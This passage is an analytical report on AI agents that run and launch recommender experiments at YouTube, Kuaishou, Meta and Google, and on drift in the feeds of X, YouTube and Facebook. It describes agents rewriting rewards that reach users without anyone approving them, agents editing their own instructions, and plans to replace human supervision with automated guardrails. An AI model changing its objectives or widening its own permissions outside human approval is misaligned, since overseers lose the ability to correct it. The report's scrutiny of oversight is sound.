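Engineers still present the initial research idea to the offline agent and review the metrics from live experiments at the end. In between, a rewritten reward can reach some users without anyone's approval. This is a large transfer of control, since approval could have been required for a change of objective.

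The agents run roughly 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten in the manual workflow. Wang and colleagues report zero engineering hours per experiment, down from one to ten. That figure presumably excludes the two steps that engineers still perform. The weekly total doesn't separate offline experiments from live ones, so it is unclear how many results reach a reviewer each week.

The table gives the main gains, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A "surface" is a part of YouTube where recommendations appear.

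| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for the surface |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| New network structure | +0.06% [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14% [0.08, 0.21] |
| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% [−0.05, 0.01] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| New reward | +0.05% [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17% [0.13, 0.22] |
| Tuning of the reward's settings | +0.05% [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21% [0.13, 0.29] |
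| Second surface: new training algorithm | +0.03% [0.01, 0.05] | +0.16% [0.06, 0.26] |
| Second surface: new network structure | +0.08% [0.04, 0.13] | +1.10% [0.98, 1.22] |

These gains are small but compare well with human work. On average, the agents' changes did better than 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the surface metric. Wang and colleagues don't name either metric, so outsiders can't tell whether a gain means more satisfied users. The choice of metric matters. For example, the refined network structure raised the surface metric with no detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, as one would expect if it mostly drew viewing away from other parts of the site.

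Keeping people involved at the idea stage may improve results. *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents acting as recommendation engineers, found that the agents' improvements were 13.35% larger when they received ideas from human experts or frontier research than when they used their own. However, an agent can read research papers without an engineer's help. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents for large search rankers that accepted 325 of 1,097 candidate changes in one campaign, and several of the improvements were structures the team had never tried. The human advantage in ideas may therefore not last, and it is a weak basis for oversight.

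### AgentX keeps more checkpoints, with flexible limits

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, lets its agents propose the ideas as well. *AgentX* (2026) reports on three weeks in which three copies of the system worked on the main feed and on recommendations for local services. They produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 did well enough to launch.

Most rejections at the review stage were for logistical reasons. Almost two-thirds of the 268 rejected ideas failed because something else, usually another experiment, already held the setting they needed. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, failed mainly because the hypothesis was weak or the idea threatened a guardrail. That figure may be too low, since *AgentX* counts each idea under only one reason and gives most other reasons priority. Even so, the low pass rate of 28% is weak evidence of how carefully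 anyone considered the effects on users.

People have a formal role in the process. A reviewer can approve, revise, defer or reject the ideas that the agents shortlist. The launch agent's published instructions forbid it to create an A/B test itself, and it may start the gradual release only when a person authorises it. Ordinary software also limits the agents. A whitelist defines which settings they may change, and each change first reaches a small share of traffic for a minimum period. If monitoring detects instability, the release stops.

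The guardrails allow some exceptions. Each business area has its own, and a few more cover the stability of the wider platform. The system combines several business measures into a single score, so gains in some can outweigh a fall in another. A severe fall blocks the launch, but people review moderate falls and may approve the change anyway if its gain is large enough.

There is a good statistical reason for this. Suppose a harmless change is tested against 20 independent guardrails, each with a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a fall. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, so a strict veto would discard many good changes. But flexible limits can let small losses add up. If ten launches each lower some measure of user well-being by 0.1%, and each adds enough watch time to offset the loss, the measure ends up about 1% lower. People may have approved every trade-off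 without deciding that the total loss was acceptable.

One of Kuaishou's own cases shows how an objective can change along the way. The goal was to increase watch time on the main feed while keeping other measures stable. The agents proposed a bonus for videos that people share, save or replay:

S₁ = B·(1 + β·P)

B is a score oriented towards relevance, P measures the sharing, saving and replaying, and β is a fixed weight. Watch time rose by only 0.021%, which was not statistically reliable. The evaluation agent's diagnosis was that the formula also rewarded bait-like videos, which people share and replay too. The next version was

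S₂ = D·(1 + β(u)·max(P − τ, 0))

where D is a score oriented towards viewing time, β(u) depends on how active the user is, and τ is a threshold. Watch time rose by 0.071% and the user-experience guardrails held steady.

Replacing B with D changed what the formula rewards from relevance to viewing time, though *AgentX* presents this version as more constrained. The threshold, described as a quality gate, doesn't obviously solve the problem either, because it removes videos with a low P and the worry was about bait with a high P. With τ at 0.3, a bait video with a P of 0.8 keeps a bonus of 0.5, while a good video with a P of 0.5 keeps only 0.2. A reviewer would have to read the formula to notice this, because the metrics looked fine.

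Automation also changes the number and size of launches. Each copy of AgentX produced 1.1 launchable changes a week, compared with 0.08 for an engineer, though the engineer's ideas succeeded nearly twice as often (5.1% against 2.7%). Dividing the reported gains by the number of launches suggests that an engineer's launch added about 0.2% to time spent in the app, while each of AgentX's eight main-feed launches added about 0.07%. For the same total gain from AgentX, reviewers would have to judge about three times as many changes, each with an effect harder to distinguish from noise.

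### A score that counts human help as a failure

AgentX rates its coding agent with a formula that may look alarming to anyone concerned with oversight:

Q = 0.06s₁ + 0.12s₂ + 0.22s₃ + 0.08s₄ + 0.06s₅ + 0.18s₆ + 0.18s₇ + 0.10s₈

Each s runs from 0 to 1. The term with the largest weight, s₃, falls when the agent invents data fields. The term s₇ is 1 if nobody had to intervene by hand and 0 if somebody did. Code that is perfect on every other term scores 1.00 without human intervention and 0.82 with it.

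This score measures how reliably the agent writes code and does not set rules about who governs the recommender. If an engineer has to step in to fix the code, the agent did not write it reliably, and a score that leaves out the fix would overrate the agent. A person still approves the idea before the agent codes it, and a person still creates the live test afterwards. The score also differs from the criteria that AgentX uses to revise the coding agent's instructions, which cover correctness, completeness, safe defaults and style but not human intervention. It would become a governance problem if managers started using it to decide how often engineers should step in.

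In its original version, AgentX revises its own agents by editing the instructions of one agent at a time. It keeps an edit only if the new instructions score better than the old ones on the same replayed tasks and pass a safety check, which includes checking that they preserve the requirements for human review.

*RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested giving a system broader permission to change the agents that generate and check ideas. The system's test score was 3.85 out of 5 when it could edit one agent, 4.07 when it could edit all of them, and 4.06 when it could also add and remove agents. Cycling from narrow to broad permissions worked best, at 4.34. A company therefore has a performance reason to widen the permissions, at least some of the time. The system cannot edit the scoring rubrics and verifiers, which people control, but it can edit the validating agent, which decides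 which ideas people see.

### CORAL changes the live system every three days

Meta's CORAL goes further on the launch decision. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe a language model that reconfigures a live recommender on a three-day cycle. An operator chooses an objective J, here engagement, and a budget B. In each cycle t, the system looks for the configuration s that

maximises J_t(s), subject to c_t(s) ≤ B

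where c is the operating cost. The model studies recent statistics, recalls its earlier changes and their measured effects, and proposes new settings. The system then applies them directly to the live recommender.

An ordinary program enforces the budget. If the proposal would exceed it, an optimiser substitutes the nearest configuration that fits, because, as Azhar and colleagues explain, a language model can't guarantee by itself that it will respect a hard limit. YouTube's published template for the online agent lacks this useful safeguard and instead gives the guardrails as text for the language model to follow. CORAL's guarantee covers only the budget, so it doesn't ensure that engagement is a good objective or that users benefit from more of it.

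On one video service, CORAL adjusted how many candidates each retrieval source could contribute. The first round increased watch time slightly. In the second, the agent changed the allocation too aggressively and the effect was neutral. After several more cycles, video-viewing sessions were up by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%, at no extra serving cost. On another service, CORAL divided computing capacity among groups of users and saved millions of dollars a year with no significant change in engagement. Both powers are narrower than rewriting a reward, though the choice of sources determines which posts the ranker can consider.

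A person currently supervises the loop and tracks the effects of its changes, a role described as "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Azhar and colleagues expect this supervision to be "progressively replaced by the harness's automated guardrails" as confidence in the agent grows. These guardrails check that a configuration is feasible, limit the size of each change and enforce safety constraints. The plan doesn't specify what evidence would justify the extra confidence.

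This plan is harder to accept because CORAL's memory covers only three cycles, or nine days. A short memory suits a system that must adapt to changing conditions, but some effects, such as people slowly growing tired of the feed, may take a month to appear. By then the agent's memory no longer includes the change that caused them, so someone outside the loop would have to link the two.

### Reviewers with a narrower job

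A company can keep human review and still hand most of the judgement to the system. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tunes shopping recommendations at Kuaishou. Human experts may block a strategy before it goes live if it endangers the system as a whole, but they don't modify it or intervene in judgements about its benefits.

For those judgements the system uses a formula. With a single core metric, a single guardrail and equal importance weights, it reduces to

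U = ρ₁·Δ₁ − λ·max(0, −ρ₂·Δ₂)

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the core metric and the guardrail, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the system's confidence in those measurements, and λ sets how heavily a guardrail loss counts. Suppose sales rise by 3% with a confidence of 0.9, the guardrail falls by 1% with a confidence of 0.3, and λ is 2. Then U = 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1. If the confidence in the guardrail measurement were 1, U would be 0.7. Discounting noisy measurements is reasonable for gains, but here it also makes a harm count for less when it is hard to measure. The formula is therefore likely to neglect the harms that experts might worry about most because nobody has measured them well.

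In live tests on 10% of traffic, A/B Agent tried five strategies in eight days. The last one raised the value of goods sold by 4.829% (interval 2.38% to 7.27%). Human experts took longer, 14 days, and reached 2.679% (interval −0.22% to 5.58%). The intervals overlap, so the agent's result may not be better. All four guardrail metrics moved in the right direction, but each of their intervals includes zero. The final test lasted two days, which is too short to reveal a slow effect on users.

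Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *AgenticRecTune* that the system at Google Discover, a feed of articles and other media, no longer requires human effort. But they also say that the system's operators must review an A/B test before it starts. They most likely mean that agents do the work and a person approves it.

That signature matters because the agents tune the weights that combine a model's predictions into a final score, and those weights define the feed's objective, as the bicycle and prank videos showed. But by the time of the review, a critic agent has filtered the proposals, and another agent has used earlier tests to rewrite the guidance for future proposals and narrow the range of values to explore. Engineers can inspect what the system has learned, but the required review comes only just before a test begins. A person who rejects a bad proposal may never learn which alternatives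 the system has already ruled out.

Other teams automate the laborious steps but keep firmer human control over launches. In AutoLR, agents work alone until the offline test ends, engineers choose what enters a live test, and Launch Review still decides on full release. *AURA* (2026) gives its agents read-only access to data, confines their code changes to an isolated copy and requires a named engineer to approve acting on a finding. *RecSys Factory* (2026) uses approval cards to trace a person's consent to its effect in production, though so far only in a 16-run pilot with test-user traffic.

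A final review can miss errors that build up before it. Zhang and colleagues call one such process the "KEEP ratchet". Suppose agents try 100 changes that have no effect, and random error gives the measured scores a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the system keeps each change that beats the best score so far, the best score will end about 0.25 points above the true score. Because the best score never falls, it looks like steady progress. Later experiments build on the code from each accepted change, so by the time people see a candidate, it may rest on several earlier "improvements" that were only luck. AutoLR completed 1,586 evaluations, and nine Launch Reviews documented positive live results, so reviewers who see only finished candidates miss most of this history.

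### Does setting the limits amount to control?

The developers' best argument is that leaving a recommender alone is also risky. Azhar and colleagues point out that engineers set many values by hand and seldom revise them, while users, content and neighbouring models keep changing. Outdated settings most hurt new users and those with little history, because engineers rely on average metrics, which hardly reflect these users. When CORAL set separate allocations for different groups, viewing sessions among new users with little history rose by 0.23%.

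Frequent adjustment is a sensible response to this kind of drift. But CORAL measures the shortfall against the best achievable engagement. If engagement has become a poor measure of what people want, reducing that shortfall faster makes the mismatch worse. The argument supports automating the search for good settings much more strongly than it supports removing the people who can question the objective.

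Developers also argue that people keep control and exercise it from a better position. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to concentrate on strategic guardrails, ethical constraints and the system's long-term vision. *AgentX* similarly predicts that they will define which problems are worth exploring. That would put people over the loop, which seems right for thousands of minor settings, because adjusting learning rates gives an engineer little meaningful control over a feed.

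The systems meet the four-part test unevenly. People still set the broadest goals, including M at YouTube and J at Meta. But agents write the reward at YouTube, moved a formula from relevance to viewing time at Kuaishou, and tune the scoring weights at Google. Those details define much of the goal in practice. The limits are also narrower than the talk of ethical constraints suggests, since the published examples mostly concern costs, sales, engagement and technical stability. Companies can also remove the limits through which people govern a system, as X did with its hand-written ranking rules.

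Noticing a departure from the goal is even harder, regardless of whether reviewers catch errors when they look. People largely review the same metrics that the agents are trying to raise, so both can miss a fault in a metric. These systems do best at allowing timely correction. Gradual release limits how many users a bad change reaches, and a three-day cycle allows a quick reversal. However, this helps only with problems that show up quickly, and after dozens of small launches it may be difficult to work out which one to reverse.

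The requirement for an informed decision is the weakest point. A/B Agent's experts have no say over benefits, and YouTube's engineers must review the metrics but need not approve the rewritten reward before users receive it. A modest remedy would be to let agents continue adjusting training algorithms and computing budgets under automatic limits, but require a person to read and approve any change to a reward, a scoring weight or a guardrail. None of the five systems below divides changes in exactly this way.

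| Decision | YouTube | AgentX | CORAL | A/B Agent | AgenticRecTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | People set top metrics; agents rewrite the reward | People set the aim; agents may change the formula | People set the objective and budget | People set the target and guardrails | People set metrics; agents narrow the search |
| Idea | Engineers start it; agents develop it | Agents propose; people approve | Agent | Agents | Agents |
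| Code or settings | Agents | Agents | Agent, within a fixed budget | Agents | Agents |
| Offline test | Agents | Agents | Program checks feasibility | Agents and fixed rules | Critic agent |
| Live test | Agents start and stop it | People create it and authorise gradual release | Agent applies changes directly | People may block system-level risks | People review it before it starts |
| Launch | Engineers review the metrics | Agents give a verdict; people judge exceptions | Agent, every three days | Not specified | Not specified |
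| Later review | Not specified | Agents store lessons for new ideas | Agent reassesses; a person supervises for now | Agents compare versions | Agents update their guidance |

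## What happened when X removed its hand-written ranking rules?

The companies in the last section let agents tune their ranking rules. X, formerly Twitter, replaced most of its rules with a single model, a version of the Grok language model built by xAI, the AI company of X's owner, Elon Musk. X has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, so outsiders can follow a good part of what happened next.

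### From rules to one model

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced many heuristics, or hand-written rules of thumb, in X's older code, which the company first published in 2023 and last updated in September 2025. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which X sells, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. It also usually required "social proof", a like or follow from someone in the user's network, before showing the user a stranger's post. Such rules are crude, but people who read the code can see what they do and argue about them.

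Bekavac and Mayer found that the September 2025 release still contained the file with the social-proof rule, but that the feed no longer used it. The link between a user's friends and their feed may therefore have weakened before Grok took over.

In October 2025 Musk wrote that X was "aiming for deletion of all heuristics within 4 to 6 weeks." According to Social Media Today, Grok would read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, and match them to users. Musk later said that the feed had been "purely AI" since November.

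X published the rewritten code in January 2026. The company said in the repository's introduction, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), that it had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a fact that an engineer chooses to compute for the model, such as whether two users follow each other. The new model instead uses the user's recent history, which Social Media Today put at the last 128 posts the user engaged with.

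### What people still decided

"Purely AI" was an exaggeration. Grok predicts how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions, but a weighted sum like Instagram's still turns those predictions into a score. The introduction lists fifteen actions, including likes, replies and reposts, which raise the score, and blocks, mutes and reports, which lower it. The May 2026 code still contains the engineer-tuned sum, with 22 weighted actions, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, whose author had assumed the sum was gone.

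People chose the weights that X applies to Grok's predicted probabilities, and those weights can determine which of two posts ranks higher, as with the bicycle and prank videos. According to two readings of the code that X released in August 2026, a like had a weight of 0.5 points and "not interested" had a weight of -43.2. A 0.1% chance of "not interested" therefore cancelled most of the benefit of a 10% chance of a like (0.043 points against 0.050).

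X also kept a set of filters. Before scoring, the system drops posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain muted words or come from blocked accounts. After scoring, it removes spam and violent material. Another step adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Another surviving rule limits repetition of the same author. The author's first post keeps its full score, but the second post's score is multiplied by a decay factor and the third's by that factor squared, according to code comments reproduced in *x algo scoring*. If the factor were one half, three posts that each scored 8 would count as 8, 4 and 2.

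This rule only covers repetition by the same author. Grok scores each post separately, so the score can't reflect that the user is about to get nine other posts on the same quarrel by different people. The May code included an experimental step to make the selection more varied, which suggests that X's engineers knew of the problem. Antipov's Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists measures against a monotonous feed among the contents of the August release.

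X's staff still set the objective after the change, but they could no longer write down a particular reason, such as "people want to hear from their friends", and be sure that the system would act on it.

### Friends go missing

In January, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that new users were spending more time on the site. Musk said that month, "Yes, the algorithm sucks".

The complaint that led to action came in June from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a post he later deleted, he wrote that X felt more aggressive than ever and that its algorithm encouraged this. Musk replied, "We need a complete overhaul of the algorithm." Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* also records Bier's explanation that the old system had a separate source for posts a user's friends had liked. He said the new one could infer which of those posts would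 interest the user, but showed less from friends of friends overall. He added that X should preserve long-term relationships between users and not optimise only for consumption.

On 13 July Bier announced a "small tweak" to show people's posts more often to their mutuals, the people they follow who also follow them. "We noticed this data was missing from the algo," he wrote (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). Friends had been appearing less often in people's replies, and the reply section had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers.

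The 128-post history may be one reason even a capable model couldn't work out who a user's friends were. Someone who engages with 40 posts a day fills it in a little over three days, so it will often contain nothing from a friend who posts once a week. Clicks soon drop out of this record, unlike a decision to follow someone back, which is a lasting sign of interest. The feedback loop makes the loss worse, because users can't engage with friends' posts that the feed never shows them.

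It is less clear what was missing. Two months before Bier's announcement, X's description of its May release already listed "mutual follow graphs" and "mutual follow scores" among the data that the feed fetched. Machine Learning At Scale identifies the scores as Jaccard scores, which measure how much two groups overlap. If two users have 100 different connections between them and share 20, the score is 0.2. The system may have fetched this data without the ranking model using it. Or the gap may have been in how X orders replies, which may not use the same ranker as the main feed. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, describes the fix as a boost to replies under friends' posts, while MediaPost's *X* (2026) connects the fault with the main feed.

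### Drift or an engineering omission?

On one reading, the feed drifted as each update learned from a feed that the previous one had filled. Arguments between strangers drew replies, which raised scores. Users noticed the change in tone, and the company corrected it. Karpathy's complaint fits this account. So does a Stanford-led study, reported in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

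The other reading is that engineers removed or failed to connect a useful signal during a hurried rewrite, and nobody caught the error for months. Bier's words support this, and MediaPost called the fault a "coding glitch". If the signal disappeared when the feed became "purely AI" in November 2025, the repair came about eight months later. Bier did not give a date, so the delay may have been shorter or longer.

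An omission should cause a sudden drop in the share of posts and replies from mutuals on the day of a release, while drift should cause a slow decline over many updates. X has not published figures for that share over time. Nor has it published a comparison with users left on the old rules, which would have shown how much of the change came from the new system. Outsiders have had to rely on rough comparisons. Roboin's author, for example, reads friends' posts in separate lists and says that they rarely appear in the For You feed.

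For the mutual-follow signal, omission is the better-supported explanation, because Bier, who was in charge of the product, described it that way and the remedy was to add the data back. But omission doesn't explain his remark about optimising only for consumption. That remark concerns the objective, which would have neglected friendships even with all the data in place. The omission probably removed a counterweight and the feedback loop did further damage, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the public record.

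X's usual measures don't seem to have revealed the problem. The time new users spent was rising in January, as one would expect if the feed had become both more absorbing and less friendly. Bier did not say how his team noticed the missing data, so an internal check may have found it. But a public complaint in late June was followed by a promise to pass on the feedback and a fix within about three weeks, which suggests that people's complaints prompted the search. The problem took much longer to notice than to correct. The feed may have done more than annoy people in the meantime, since it appeared to shift users' political opinions in an experiment described by Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026).

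### The rules come back

X kept the new system, but over the next five months its staff added many specific instructions to it. On 13 August the company published its working weights, filters and ranking configuration. The release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

In October Musk announced two changes, one to better predict how long a user would spend on a post and the other to identify posts that people read to the end. Finishing a post is arguably better evidence of interest than an angry reply, but it is still a proxy, and reading time also rises when a post is long or confusing. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X did not explain when the models would reach users or how much weight they would have relative to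 likes and replies.

The most detailed account of the latest changes is a user's thread from December 2026, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by ThePeterMick, who reads each code release with the help of an AI model. The thread is an enthusiast's interpretation, not a statement by X. One of its figures, 20 points for copying a link, matches earlier reporting. According to Antipov's August headline, copying a link was worth 40 likes, which is 20 points at 0.5 points per like.

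According to the thread, X added labels on 19 November for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and in December it began checking them while building each feed. The thread quotes X's description of the reply label: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." That could lower a post's score a lot. By the thread's figures, a reply from a mutual is worth 20 points and a like 0.708, so a 2% chance of a mutual's reply adds 0.4 points, as much as a 56% chance of a like. However, the public code doesn't include the last switch that would make the ranking use the label. ThePeterMick thinks it is probably on but can't confirm it.

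A year after Musk promised to delete all heuristics, X's engineers were writing new ones. If the 20-point figure is right, mutual follows, which X restored to the algorithm in July, now have their own weight. The same code holds back posts older than 48 hours and tests new posts from smaller accounts on people who don't follow them. Another rule, written but switched off, would show only one copy of an image that many accounts had posted.

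The thread also tracks the penalty for "not interested", which rose from 43.2 points in August to 47.52, 52.272, 53.07 and finally 55.72. The first two increases are exactly 10% and the last is almost exactly 5%. Such round percentages suggest that a person chose them, although an automatic tuner with a fixed step size could also produce them.

The penalty for "not interested" rose by 29% between August and December. But if a like was worth 0.5 points in August and 0.708 in December, its weight rose by 42%, so one "not interested" cancelled about 86 likes in August and 79 in December. Because ranking depends on the weights relative to each other, X would have become slightly more lenient about unwanted posts, measured against likes, despite the larger penalty.

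### What outsiders can verify from the code

What X has disclosed varies a good deal from one release to the next.

| Release | What X published | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | About 615,000 lines of the older system | The ranking models, Grok's instructions and the live weights |
| January 2026 | The rewritten, Grok-based system | The weights, the trained model and its training data |
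| May 2026 | A small trained model and a program to run it | The live weights |
| August 2026 | The weights, filters and ranking configuration | Proof that the live system matches the code |

Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 code by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back to its source. At 13 points, they could trace no further in the published code because the feed depended on a model, list, service or setting that X had not released. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, and the real values were set elsewhere. They also found 36 references to settings in leftover 2023 code that the feed no longer used, so a careless auditor could have accused X of practices it had already dropped.

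The released code showed that the ranking model used an author's checkmark as an input, but not whether the checkmark raised or lowered a post's score. The code also labelled posts by political leaning. Nothing in the released ranking code used that label, but the repository didn't show whether some unreleased service did.

The August release discloses some of what the older code left out. Readers can now see how X weighs a reply against a like and compare one release with the next. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. They can't reconstruct a feed from the weights alone, because scores also depend on Grok's predictions, which depend on what the model has learned from users. For this reason, Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University, commenting on the January code in Engadget's *X's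 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), wanted to see the training data. A model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the code around it.

Published code is therefore of limited use for detecting drift. The next release shows when an engineer has changed a weight, but retraining can gradually change what Grok predicts, and so change the feed, without altering a line of code. To detect that, outsiders would need dated copies of the model, or records of what the feed showed to comparable users over several months.

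The missing mutual-follow data is a good test of how much the code helped. In May, X's description listed mutual follows among the data the feed fetched, so readers could reasonably have concluded that the feed took friendships into account. In July, Bier said the data was missing. That same month, Musk promised to invite third-party reviewers to check whether the live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). To catch this fault, such reviewers would have had to check which data the live ranker used, as well as whether the two sets of code matched.

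## What do company records show about drift on other platforms?

X's fault with friends' posts came to light after a public complaint. For other platforms, outsiders rely mostly on companies' own accounts, leaked documents and lawsuits. Besides what went wrong, these sources sometimes show who noticed and whether managers then chose to leave the problem unfixed. This matters for oversight because leaving a problem unfixed is a decision, even if a bad one, only when the company knows about it.

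### YouTube gives up clicks

YouTube says it aims to help people find videos that they want to watch and that give them value. In 2011, its system optimised for clicks and views, according to an employee quoted in Social Media Today's *YouTube provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*. A 2021 account by YouTube illustrates the problem with a viewer who wants Wimbledon highlights but clicks on one video after another of somebody talking about the match. If the sixth video has the highlights, the search produces six clicks and, by that measure, looks six times as successful as finding the right video at once.

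YouTube added watch time as an objective for its recommender in 2012. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change. An automatic tuner set to prevent drops in views would have rejected it, so a person had to decide that views were no longer worth protecting.

Watch time also includes hours that people stay up late watching random videos and then regret. YouTube therefore started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Most views get no rating, so a model predicts the missing ones. Staff test the model by comparing its predictions with real ratings kept out of the training data. This test can reveal poor predictions, but it can't show whether YouTube is asking viewers the right question.

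Viewers noticed some of these problems themselves. In January 2019, YouTube said that viewers' frustration with misleading titles "a few years ago" had led it to focus on satisfaction instead of views. Later, people who had watched a single recipe complained of endless cookie videos, much like the runaway feed of type A videos described earlier. YouTube responded by recommending videos from a wider set of topics. YouTube dates the lesson about clicks to 2011 and the remedy to 2012, so fixing the click problem took about a year, though viewers may have been annoyed for longer.

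### Limits on borderline videos

Satisfaction is not a sufficient goal either. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but it still doesn't want to recommend that video. On 25 January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. The day before, according to *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019), BuzzFeed had described how the site's recommendations led viewers to such material. BuzzFeed's article may have hastened the announcement, but YouTube had probably been preparing the change for longer than a day.

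At YouTube, human evaluators rate videos for inaccuracy, deception and potential harm, and a model trained on their ratings is applied to the whole site. The system then demotes any video the model classifies as borderline, however much people watch it. By June 2019, US views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half, according to the company's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019). By that autumn, after more than 30 changes, the time US viewers spent watching these videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average, according to its *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019).

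The 70% is measured from January 2019, but YouTube did not publish the level at that time. If the company uses the same classifier to demote videos and to count them, any video the classifier misses is neither demoted nor counted. In 2021, YouTube said that recommended borderline content made up well below 1% of consumption and that it wanted such views to be below 0.5% of the total.

The public accounts don't establish when YouTube's staff first noticed the problem with conspiracy videos, so it is unclear whether managers knew about it long before they acted. Staff did understand that popular material could be unwelcome, because YouTube had kept racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011 and demoted tabloid-style videos after noticing them on home pages in 2015.

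Demoting the tabloid videos apparently did not hurt the company's business. Over two and a half months, watch time rose by 0.5% compared with having no limits. YouTube chose to publish this result and may have less favorable ones it has not published, but the result is a useful counterexample to the assumption that improving a feed must reduce engagement.

### Facebook counts arguments as meaningful

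In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave his product managers a new goal. Until then they had tried to show each user relevant posts, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more with one another. Passive viewing was worse for well-being, he argued, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a less public reason found in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

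Facebook measured its success by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved.

Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 300 likes and 5 significant comments. Leaving the multipliers aside, it scores 300 + 150 = 450, because each like is worth 1 point and each significant comment 30. A provocative article with 60 likes and 20 significant comments, most of them hostile, scores 60 + 600 = 660. The formula ranks the article higher because it counts comments whether or not people enjoyed the conversation.

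Something similar happened with a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them critical of BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the ranking gave them as much weight as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. His company had a commercial interest in the ranking, but Facebook's own researchers were reaching similar conclusions. In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team had raised its share of negative posts from half to 80%, and that the team attributed this to the new algorithm. The feedback loop thus included readers as well as publishers and politicians, who learned which posts ranked well and made more of them. As a result, the feed could become angrier even while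 the ranking weights stayed the same.

In the summer of 2018, repeated surveys found that many Facebook users thought their feeds had got worse. Outsiders could also see a change by the following spring, when the tracking company NewsWhip found that divisive topics were prominent and that "angry" reactions dominated many pages, as Nieman Lab reported. Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to "downstream MSI", a component that raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In the spring of 2020, nearly two years after the surveys, Facebook reduced the component for civic and health information.

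Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the fix to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook did not announce until August 2021 that it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely users were to comment on or share political content.

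Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric as a proxy for conversations that were good for people. By 2020, employees who proposed a fix for bad conversations had to show that it wouldn't lower MSI much. YouTube had faced the same conflict between a metric and its purpose in 2012, and accepted a loss of views.

Zuckerberg's position had some basis, because MSI measured something real. One memo found that users considered content from close connections more meaningful, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook daily. A Facebook spokesman also pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the site existed. Some of the outside evidence is weak because other causes could explain it. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but those months followed clashes over Catalan independence, which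 would have made people angry anyway. The case against the 2018 change depends more on Facebook's own surveys and tests, which its managers already had.

### Three years of points for anger

From 2017, Facebook's ranking algorithm valued each emoji reaction at five likes, according to company documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like", so the post had probably made a stronger impression. An employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible.

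The algorithm treated every reaction as a signal to show more similar posts, but people also used "angry" to object to a post. Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to signal dislike that way, although the algorithm would have counted the reaction in favor of showing more of what the user disliked.

In 2018, Facebook cut the value of each reaction to four likes. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions, but its worldwide expansion was blocked at the last minute. A later attempt that year also failed. In 2020, Facebook lowered each reaction to one and a half likes, and in September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. The September change came about three years after the first warning and more than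 a year after the proposal.

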